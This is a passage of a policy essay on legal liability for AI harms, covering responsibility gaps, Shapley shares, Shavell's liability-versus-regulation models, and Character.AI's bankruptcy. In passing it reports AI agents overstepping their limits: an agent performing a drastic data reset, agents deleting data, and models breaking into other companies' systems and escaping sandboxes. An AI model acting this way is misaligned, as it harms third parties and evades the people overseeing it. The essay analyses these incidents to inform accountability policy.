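The Shapley shares seem fairer to the small factories, but a company could take advantage of them. Suppose B and C used to be a single plant producing 20 kg of pollution. Its share would have been 1/2, the same as A's. Splitting the plant in two cut the owner's total share to 1/3 without reducing the pollution. A court using Shapley shares would have to check which contributors were really one business.

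Shapley shares also don't depend on knowledge or fault. Leaving out the agent, Ash's case has four contributors, and each would bear a quarter of the cost. But Natalie approved the reset twice after Ash had described it as drastic, while the model's developer probably knew only in general terms that its models could be manipulated. Natalie was a researcher testing the agent, so there is little reason to blame her. But if a malicious stranger had done the same, few people would want the stranger to pay only as much as Chris.

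Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to combine cause and knowledge in a single share of responsibility. They measure a party's causal contribution by how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm. The party's share is proportional to this contribution if a reasonably informed actor in its position could have foreseen the harm. The shares must add up to 1, so any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap.

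This gives a sensible answer when three failures were all necessary, but it has the same weakness as the but-for test. If either of two agents would have deleted the data on its own, removing one leaves the probability of loss at 100%. Both firms' contributions are then zero, and the whole loss goes into the remainder. Hu and colleagues' experiments do not resolve this, because they tested whether software could spot failing agents early from records of their actions, not whether the shares were fair.

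### Decisions by a group

Groups within a single firm make many important decisions about AI, including whether to release a model. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a model is secure, reliable and lawful, and the firm will release it if a majority approves it on each point. Anna thinks it is insecure but otherwise fine. Ben objects only to its reliability, and Carla only to its legality. The model passes on each point by two votes to one, so the firm releases a model that every reviewer would have rejected.

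Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and they disagree about whether anyone is responsible for the result. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Philip Pettit and others think such a procedure can leave a responsibility gap. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees replied in 2011 that there is no gap if members are allowed to vote against their real opinions. Anna could have tried to stop the release by voting against the model on all three points.

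In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) consider fragmentation as well as gaps. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. For example, Ben and Carla passed the model on security, while Anna and Carla passed it on reliability. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, any procedure without gaps or fragmentation is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision.

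As Jiang and Naumov summarize it, the theorem assumes that all members judge the options at the same time, using criteria fixed in advance. A member counts as responsible for an outcome if they did not take the most effective action to prevent it. Firms in a value chain act at different times and seldom vote together, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Even where the theorem applies, it is not a good reason to appoint a dictator, because a single manager would be clearly responsible for the release but would have to judge security, reliability and law alone. Fragmentation is a smaller problem, as long as somebody is responsible for each feature that matters. It may even help a victim find out who approved the security tests.

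### Deciding in turn

Later work examines what changes if people decide one after another and can see the earlier decisions. Jiang and Naumov use a strict definition, under which an actor is responsible only if one of its available actions would have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of the pollutant and decide at the same time. Neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so if both dump, neither is responsible. Chockler and Halpern would assign each a responsibility of 1/2.

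In another version of the example, factory B decides after seeing what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, there is still a gap, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have dumped anyway. But by holding back, A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if *n* actors each act once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*.

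The order in which people choose can also determine how many of them are responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that needs a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose red, white or blue. If they choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure and each may leave it to the other. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she matches neither. Her teammates' choices still affect the result, so avoiding both a responsibility gap and shared blame does not always require a dictator.

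Sometimes the order of decisions doesn't help identify who is responsible. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition to stop an execution. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused. On the strict definition, nobody is responsible for executing an innocent prisoner, which is hard to accept and suggests that the definition requires too much power. If both refuse, Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns each of them a responsibility of 1/2, which seems closer to the truth.

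The example of the dancers suggests that the last decision before an AI agent takes an irreversible action should belong to someone who can see what has happened so far and can still refuse. If Ash had needed Chris's approval for the reset, Chris could have prevented it whatever Natalie said. But this arrangement is fair only if the last person has the time and information to use that power. Otherwise it creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for everyone else's decisions.

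### Should responsibility follow control?

A popular rule assigns responsibility to whoever controlled the relevant decision. Grote, Parker and Crowston develop it into a theory in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*. They define control as understanding a situation and being able to influence it predictably. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability gives them a motive to do so. The risk of harm rises when people have either one without the other. A firm creates both problems if it keeps control but transfers accountability to someone who lacks it.

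On this theory, the right allocation of accountability changes with the technology. A user can be accountable for a simple system if its developer has made it understandable and correctable. As a system becomes harder to understand, more accountability should move to the developer, who can freeze the system at a tested version or restrict it to the conditions it was trained for. A face recognition system, for example, might accept only photographs taken in good light. Senior managers should be accountable if they push their developers beyond what the developers can control.

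This is sensible, but Grote and colleagues offer it as propositions for others to test. The evidence they cite comes mostly from ordinary workplaces, where accountability seems less stressful for people with more control over their work. They also expect firms to negotiate a fair allocation once the firms see that cooperation benefits everyone. Their own examples, including Tesla's resistance to an American safety regulator that wanted to know more about its Autopilot system, give some reason for doubt.

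Buytaert applies the rule to open weights. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release, hosts for information about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where the manufacturer certifies the car, the driver needs a licence, and in many states a bar may be liable for serving a driver who was visibly drunk. This is fragmented responsibility in Braham and van Hees's sense. It works well when the duties are easy to separate, but it gives no method for dividing liability when several parties have failed in their duties.

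If responsibility depends on who has control when the harm happens, a firm could also reduce its responsibility by giving up control. Suppose two developers train the same model. One runs it on its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off, and the other publishes the weights. The second developer would answer for much less, although it has done nothing to make the harm less likely. Custers and colleagues note that liability may be hard to establish once an actor no longer has control. A host could also stop checking the files it distributes, and a deployer could let an agent act without approval and then say that nobody was in control.

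Buytaert answers that publishing the weights is a decision under the developer's control, and for a very dangerous model it may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. This is the tracing argument again, which works only if the developer could have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues propose a "non-evasion" condition to stop a firm from escaping responsibility through ignorance. Under this condition, a party always bears some share if it made a harm more likely and should have foreseen it, but that share may be too small to matter.

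One useful test is whether anyone else received the control that the firm gave up. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the power to set permissions passes to the product builder, who is usually better placed to use it, but nobody gains the power to recall the model. The developer therefore has a good case for not answering for another firm's careless permissions, but a much weaker one when a recall would have prevented the harm. Even then, making the developer pay cannot restore the power of recall and can only give the next developer a reason to think harder before publishing.

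## How does liability lead a developer to build controls?

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of why firms might build controls without a regulator's order. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compared negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, with strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was.

### How much care is worth taking?

In the simplest version of Shavell's model, only one party can prevent an accident. It spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident would cause harm of size *h*. The best level of care is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

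*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

As an invented example, a developer is about to release an agent that could cause an accident costing $1 billion. It can choose between three levels of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $20 million | 4% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Full | $60 million | 3% | $30 million | $90 million |

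Basic safeguards are best because they cost $20 million and reduce the expected harm by $60 million. Moving from basic to full safeguards would cost another $40 million and reduce it by only $10 million more. Under this model, the developer therefore accepts a 4% chance of a billion-dollar accident, which will seem callous to some people, especially if the harm includes deaths. The model also requires somebody to put a price on those deaths.

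American judges sometimes reason in a similar way. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. By this test, a developer is negligent for skipping basic safeguards but not for adding nothing beyond them.

### Two rules, the same safeguards

A strictly liable developer pays for both its safeguards and any damage, so its expected costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, it pays for damage only if its safeguards fall short of reasonable care. If courts correctly treat basic safeguards as reasonable, the developer's expected costs are:

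| Safeguards | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $20 million |
| Full | $90 million | $60 million |

Either way, the developer saves money by choosing basic safeguards.

A regulator could get the same result by requiring basic safeguards, but it would have to know that they were the right ones. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, makes this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a Californian policy report. Liability leaves the choice to companies, which LawAI describes as often the best placed to find cost-effective ways of reducing risk. If the developer found a safeguard that worked as well as the basic ones for half the price, under strict liability it would adopt the safeguard at once and save $10 million. Under negligence, it might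 hesitate until it knew whether a court would accept the substitute.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, writing for LawAI, adds that liability does not require anyone to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because courts respond to injuries that have already happened. But the developer has to choose its safeguards before any injury, using its own estimate of the risk. If it thinks each chance of an accident is a tenth of the true figure, having no safeguards appears to cost $10 million, while basic safeguards appear to cost $24 million under strict liability and $20 million under negligence. An overconfident developer would therefore skip them under either rule, but a regulator with a better estimate could require them.

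### Whether to go ahead at all

Strict liability can discourage a project that would go ahead under negligence. Suppose the agent is worth $50 million to the developer before it pays for safeguards or damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on basic safeguards and expects to keep $30 million, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $40 million in damages. It would lose $10 million on average, so it drops the project.

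Strict liability leads to the better outcome here because the project costs society $60 million and is worth only $50 million. The remaining $40 million of expected harm is the same under both rules, but under negligence the victims bear it. A court hearing a negligence claim usually considers how carefully the firm acted, and seldom whether even a careful firm should have taken on the project.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. On Shavell's model, negligence can still lead firms to choose the right safeguards, but they will go ahead with too many risky projects.

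This conclusion changes if the developer does not capture all the benefits. If users gain $30 million beyond what they pay, the project is worth $80 million to society and should go ahead, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes others but does not compensate it for the benefits they receive. How much this matters is an empirical question, and people who expect AI to bring very large public benefits will worry about it more.

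The simple model also leaves out what victims and customers can do to protect themselves. One commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI* objects that strict liability for any single party removes everyone else's incentive to take precautions. A company in PocketOS's position, for example, might not bother with separate backups if somebody else always had to pay for lost data. Courts can deal with this by reducing a careless claimant's damages, but then they have to decide what care the claimant should reasonably have taken. Shavell showed that where both sides affect the risk, no liability rule leads both to choose the right level of activity.

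### What a court has to know

Under strict liability, a court has to know whether the developer's system caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, it also has to know which safeguards were available, what they cost and how much each would have reduced the risk.

Strict liability depends more than negligence does on courts setting damages accurately. If courts valued the billion-dollar harm at only $250 million, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $25 million with no safeguards and $30 million with basic ones, so it would choose none. Under negligence, basic safeguards would still be cheaper, at $20 million, because a developer that had them would owe no damages.

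Negligence liability depends on courts recognising inadequate care. If the developer thinks there is less than a one in five chance that a court would find it negligent for having no safeguards, its expected damages fall below the $20 million cost of the safeguards, and skipping them is cheaper.

Such doubts are realistic for AI. The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that plaintiffs would probably have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is hard while norms about reasonable safety practices are still emerging. An expert witness can say what a competent surgeon would have done, but it is much less clear how long a competent AI laboratory would test an agent before connecting it to the internet, or how many of the agent's transcripts someone should read.

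Outsiders also have trouble finding out what a laboratory did. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), many laboratories are not transparent enough about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see". A court can order a company to hand over documents, but the victim must first be able to afford a lawsuit and know roughly what to ask for.

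A claim can sometimes succeed even when the developer keeps information secret. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the vehicle's data. The inference works because everyone knows that a careful driver stops at a red light. It would probably also work for an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computer, but less well for a chatbot that gave subtly bad medical advice.

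Negligence liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from July 2026, points out that a company that finds evidence of risk and then releases the model has created evidence against itself. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew of the risk, so it has less reason to avoid looking.

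A court can find a developer negligent for not running an ordinary test, but only once such a test exists. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan calls liability after the fact, used alone, inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate properly.

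### The case for calling AI ultrahazardous

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting with dynamite. They call these activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. In July 2026, as details emerged of how an OpenAI model under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, law professor Keith Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) proposed treating advanced AI as one of these activities.

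Porcaro starts from the companies' own claims that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that the models' safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If that is right, some risk to other people's computers will remain whatever precautions a company takes. He suggests making a model's hosting provider and its user jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

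He admits that courts might refuse. The doctrine traditionally covers activities that threaten injury and property damage, and most AI break-ins so far have involved data or money. He thinks courts might extend it, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could pass a law instead.

Business law professor Deven Desai identifies another obstacle in an article republished by Factkeepers as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). An activity in common usage does not normally count as abnormally dangerous, and chatbots are plainly in common usage. Desai thinks lawyers could still make a good case about an experimental system that most people cannot use and that escapes its sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other computers. He compares this to an 1868 English decision, which held that people who keep something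 "likely to do mischief if it escapes" are liable for the damage if it does.

Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He also thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

A statute could avoid the doctrinal problems. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) sets out the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would apply strict liability only to those who develop and release the most powerful systems, and only if these systems cause catastrophic harm. Negligence would presumably still govern minor errors, such as a bad restaurant booking. Limiting strict liability in this way is sensible if catastrophic risk is the risk that remains after careful development. However, the bill does nothing about smaller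 accidents, which are far more common and give a developer earlier reasons to improve its controls.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing that whoever deploys a model be treated as having done what the model did, under both criminal and civil law. One commenter replied that if his dog bites somebody, he should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat him as though he had bitten the victim on purpose. A bipartisan group of senators has also sought civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

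Shavell's model gives the commenter some support. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has enough reason to choose the right safeguards. A further penalty would be useful only if the firm expected to pay less than that, for instance because it had too little money or because nobody would trace the harm to it.

### What the industry wants

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposes strict liability because it depends on outcomes instead of conduct. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* argues that each company should be responsible for what it can control and have a duty to take reasonable care. BSA says it would make no sense to hold an egg vendor liable if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill.

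The baker example is fair when a deployer misuses a sound model. But a baker knows that eggs need cooking and for how long, while a business that buys access to a model may have no equivalent way to make it safe. In some of the 2026 break-ins, the developer was also running the model itself.

BSA also says a duty of care works especially well together with a specific list of actions that companies can take to meet it. The list would remove much of the uncertainty about negligence, since courts and developers would both know what was expected. But somebody would have to write and update the list, and it would look much like the rules of a control-based framework.

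*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies, overseen by government, should certify developers that opt in. In return, certified developers would receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Control would partly replace liability, whereas many technology investors favour the opposite substitution.

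In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That position is inconsistent with strict liability for catastrophes. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic backed an opposing bill.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has sounded more open to lawsuits in general. When Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a 2023 hearing why Congress should not just let people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already. He then said "definitely yes" to clearer laws on the technology and consumer protection. In October 2026 he said that the world would have to accept some "bad things" being done with AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world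 has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He was talking about risk, not about who should pay, so this doesn't show support for either rule.

### Liability instead of regulation?

In September 2026, several prominent Americans called for more liability, for different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a government shield against liability, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). Hawley wanted to make AI companies liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do".

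In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees with Hawley about liability but rejects Sacks's use of it as an argument against regulation, pointing out that aviation has both. He told the 2023 hearing that litigation can take a decade or more, and that it was often unclear which laws applied to AI.

A slow court can still deter a developer that expects to lose eventually. But damages awarded ten years later cost a firm much less in today's money, and its managers may have left by then. Developers would also make many releases in that decade, and would have to choose safeguards for most of them without knowing how courts would rule on the first.

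### Open models and competition

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

In the earlier example, a company that sells access to its model can raise its price to cover the $40 million of expected damages. A company that gives away an open model would have to pay the damages out of other income, so it might stop publishing weights even if the public gained more than $40 million from them.

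Whether liability leads a developer to build controls depends largely on who is liable. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever runs a model would be liable for its actions, including a company running a copy of somebody else's open model. This would protect open-source developers but give them little reason to make the weights safer before publishing them. The Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI) instead recommended strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced weights, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. That puts pressure on developers before release, but also makes them liable for strangers' crimes.

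Kahn also worries about competition. A developer that is liable for whatever its customers build may prefer to build those products itself, because it could then set the permissions and watch the results. That might make accidents less likely, but it would leave fewer independent firms. Large developers could also absorb a billion-dollar claim more easily than a start-up could.

A negligence standard may not protect small firms either. The Future of Life Institute says that developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model. LawAI would let firms in the value chain divide liability among themselves by contract, but would not let those contracts take away third parties' rights. This seems right, because a small company can at least refuse a bad contract, while a stranger whose data an agent deletes never had a chance to negotiate.

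### Does liability change behaviour?

No AI liability rule has been in force long enough to measure its effect on accidents, so the best evidence comes from other fields, especially medicine.

Doctors respond to the standard that courts apply. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Frakes studied American states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national standards. The gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. He found no corresponding effect on patients' health. This suggests that courts could change how AI developers behave by enforcing a clear standard, but the standard would have to be a good one for the change to help.

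Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a US rule that generally barred active-duty service members from suing over their treatment in military hospitals. Their families could sue, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. By comparing these groups, they estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to the patients' health. Some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits therefore seems to be wasted. An AI developer might similarly produce documents and warnings that look good in court without making the model any safer.

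Other research finds that liability improves safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, examined five states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped damages for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. Hospitals in those states gradually became less safe relative to hospitals in states that made no such change, as measured by records of avoidable complications. The gradual decline makes sense if liability works partly by getting hospitals to invest in safety systems, which take time to deteriorate.

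The evidence outside medicine is also mixed. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared American states between 1981 and 2000 and linked about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths to reforms that mostly reduced liability. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of life-saving products, such as medicines and safety equipment. States that limited liability may have differed in other ways, so the estimate is less convincing than one based on the military rule.

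Product liability can also affect firms other than the product's manufacturer. Around 1990, after a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued the large company that had supplied the material, and suppliers became wary of selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting of medical implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices.

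The developer of an open model is in some ways like those suppliers. It earns little or nothing from each product that other firms build on its model, and it could face claims over any of them. But a supplier of plastic has little influence over whether an implant is well designed, whereas a model's training affects how every agent built on it behaves. A liable developer can therefore improve more than a liable supplier can, which makes the case for accepting some loss of innovation stronger.

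## When does the threat of liability fail?

Liability leads a developer to build the right safeguards only if the developer expects to pay for nearly all the harm it might cause. If lawmakers doubt this, they can require the safeguards instead. Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), named four factors in this choice: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly made sense by these standards, since it leaves typical accidents mostly to the courts and regulates activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

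AI can cause fairly ordinary business losses, as when an agent deletes a customer's records, but it can also create the kind of hazard that governments usually regulate, as when a model helps somebody make a dangerous virus.

### Who knows more about the risk?

A developer normally knows more than a regulator about its own model, its customers and the price of a safeguard. This favours liability, because a single rule will suit some firms badly. Suppose the hypothetical developer whose agent could cause a $1 billion accident, and for which basic safeguards were best, has a rival whose agent is ten times safer. The rival's agent has a 1% chance of causing the same accident without safeguards and a 0.4% chance with basic ones. Its expected cost to society is $10 million without safeguards and $24 million with basic ones, including the price of the safeguards. A rule requiring basic safeguards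 at both firms would save $40 million at the first and waste $14 million at the second. If each firm expected to pay for its own accidents, the first would adopt basic safeguards and the second would not.

The developer's advantage in knowledge is smaller for the newest dangers. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk of misalignment if there were one, so the company's inside view may not help much on that question. Governments also know some things that developers do not, particularly about weapons and attacks on infrastructure. And a regulator that collected incident reports from every laboratory could notice a pattern that no single laboratory would see.

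### A developer that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. For example, someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount under a $100,000 judgment as under a $30,000 one.

Suppose the developer has assets of $150 million. Under strict liability, an accident costs it $150 million, and the victims bear the other $850 million. The table compares its expected costs, in millions of dollars, with those of a developer that can always pay. The last column is for a rich developer that will probably escape liability, a case discussed below.

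| Safeguards | Pays for all harm | Has only $150 million | Rich, but only a 25% chance of being held liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Basic | 60 | 26 | 30 |
| Full | 90 | 64.5 | 67.5 |

The poorer developer builds no safeguards. Basic ones would cost it $20 million and save it only $9 million in expected damages.

A developer can have enough reason to install basic safeguards even if it has less than the full $1 billion. The safeguards reduce the chance of an accident by six percentage points, so under strict liability they are worth their $20 million cost to any developer with more than about $333 million to lose. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $200 million, because a developer with basic safeguards owes nothing and so weighs their cost against a 10% chance of losing everything it has. Shavell thinks the problem is less severe under negligence because taking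 proper care removes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely.

Limited assets also affect whether a project goes ahead. The agent is worth $50 million to the developer before it pays for safeguards or damages, and a strictly liable developer with ample money would drop it. A developer with only $150 million in assets skips the safeguards, expects to pay $15 million in damages, and launches. A project that should not have gone ahead is therefore released in its most dangerous form.

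Some firms deliberately limit the assets available to pay victims. A company can put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, pay its profits out to shareholders, or borrow against its assets so that lenders are paid before victims. Legislators could discourage such borrowing by ranking injury claims above later loans, but lenders would then charge more, including to careful firms.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

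Character.AI, a company that lets people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology in 2024, was a defendant in some of these cases. In January 2026 the two companies had agreed to settle several of them.

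The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company conceded its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

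Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. At an auction in December 2026, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models for just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property. The two bids total just over $52 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at $50 million or more. People with injury claims are normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, so anyone without a settlement may recover little unless an insurer pays.

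The company asked the court to let buyers take its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). After such a sale, existing claimants usually share the proceeds, while the product continues under a new owner. A judge still had to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), forty-two state attorneys general objected that the proposed deal would not require the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. They also noted that the buyer had existed only since 13 November. Character.AI replied that no accounts of under-18s would transfer and that the buyer was committed to its safety and privacy standards. Either way, the next person harmed by the service may be suing a weeks-old company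 whose main asset cost it about $32 million.

It is hard to tell whether limited assets ever made Character.AI less careful. In late 2025, after the first lawsuits, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, so legal and regulatory pressure changed the product while the company was still solvent. But the company's value, which was based mostly on expected future profits, disappeared within four years. The leading AI developers are worth far more, but their value also depends largely on expected profits, and a serious accident could wipe out those expectations just when they had to pay damages.

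### Harm that never reaches a court

A developer with plenty of money may still expect to escape liability. Victims may not realise that an AI system caused their loss, or may be unable to prove which one did. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins in its own records, and an outside victim would have much less evidence. Harm can also be spread so thinly that few victims would sue. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $100 each, the damage is $100 million, but hardly anybody would hire a lawyer over $100. A class action can combine small claims, though companies often rule out class actions in their terms of service.

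Suppose the rich developer thinks there is only a 25% chance that a court will hold it liable for an accident. Under strict liability, its expected cost is then $25 million with no safeguards and $30 million with basic ones, so it builds none. It would build the basic safeguards only if it thought the chance of being held liable was above one in three. Under negligence, that chance would only have to be above one in five, so the threat of liability would just about work here.

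A developer can make a successful lawsuit less likely by keeping fewer logs or refusing to share them, and this is cheaper than making the agent safer. Liability therefore works better alongside a rule that requires firms to keep records and report incidents.

### Ordering the safeguards instead

If a regulator requires basic safeguards and enforces the rule, a developer must spend the $20 million even if it has few assets or hopes to escape a lawsuit. The total cost to society falls from $100 million to $60 million.

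However, the regulator may wrongly require full safeguards, which would bring the total cost to $90 million, $30 million more than necessary. That is still slightly better than no safeguards at this developer, but at the safer rival the same requirement would raise the total from $10 million to $63 million. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) showed that regulation goes wrong because regulators lack knowledge, while liability goes wrong because firms may not be sued or may be unable to pay. He concluded that using both is generally best.

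A safety rule also does little to stop projects that should not go ahead. The developer with $150 million would spend $20 million on the required safeguards, expect to pay $6 million in damages, and keep $24 million from an agent that costs society more than it is worth. To stop such a project, a regulator would have to refuse permission or charge for the remaining risk.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) showed that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine only the firms that have caused harm, while regulators check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a thousand deployers each had a 4% chance of an accident, courts would examine about 40 of them, while inspectors might have to visit all thousand. This is a good reason to rely mainly on liability for small deployers. It matters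 much less for the few laboratories that train the most powerful models, since the cost of inspecting them all would be tiny compared with the harm at stake.

### When nobody could pay

The largest developers could cover the $1 billion accident. But suppose a company with $500 billion plans to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but save the company only $250 million, so the threat of damages alone would not persuade the company to buy it.

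No developer, insurer or government has a fund that could pay for the harm from a bad enough AI catastrophe. The courts might also not be working afterwards, and if everybody died there would be no victims left to compensate. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

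Developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, most obviously that they and their families would be among the victims. This gives them some incentive to be careful, but each of them would suffer only a tiny part of the harm, and people who have persuaded themselves that a model is safe will not feel threatened. Fear of prison could also motivate people whose companies cannot pay damages, but it still depends on a court surviving to convict them.

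Irreversible harm causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. If somebody steals a dangerous model's weights and copies them around the world, a court can order damages but cannot get the copies back, so it is best to act before the theft.

### Raising the damages

If only one case in four succeeds, courts could multiply the damages by four. The rich developer would then expect to pay $100 million with no safeguards and $60 million in total with basic ones, the same as if it were always held liable. Economists have long recommended multiplying damages for harm that often goes undetected.

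The multiplier changes nothing for the developer with $150 million, which cannot pay even the original $1 billion. Together, the two problems also affect a developer with exactly $1 billion, which could pay for the harm in full but not the multiplied damages of $4 billion. With a 25% chance of liability, it would still expect to lose $25 million without safeguards and $30 million with basic ones, however large the multiplier.

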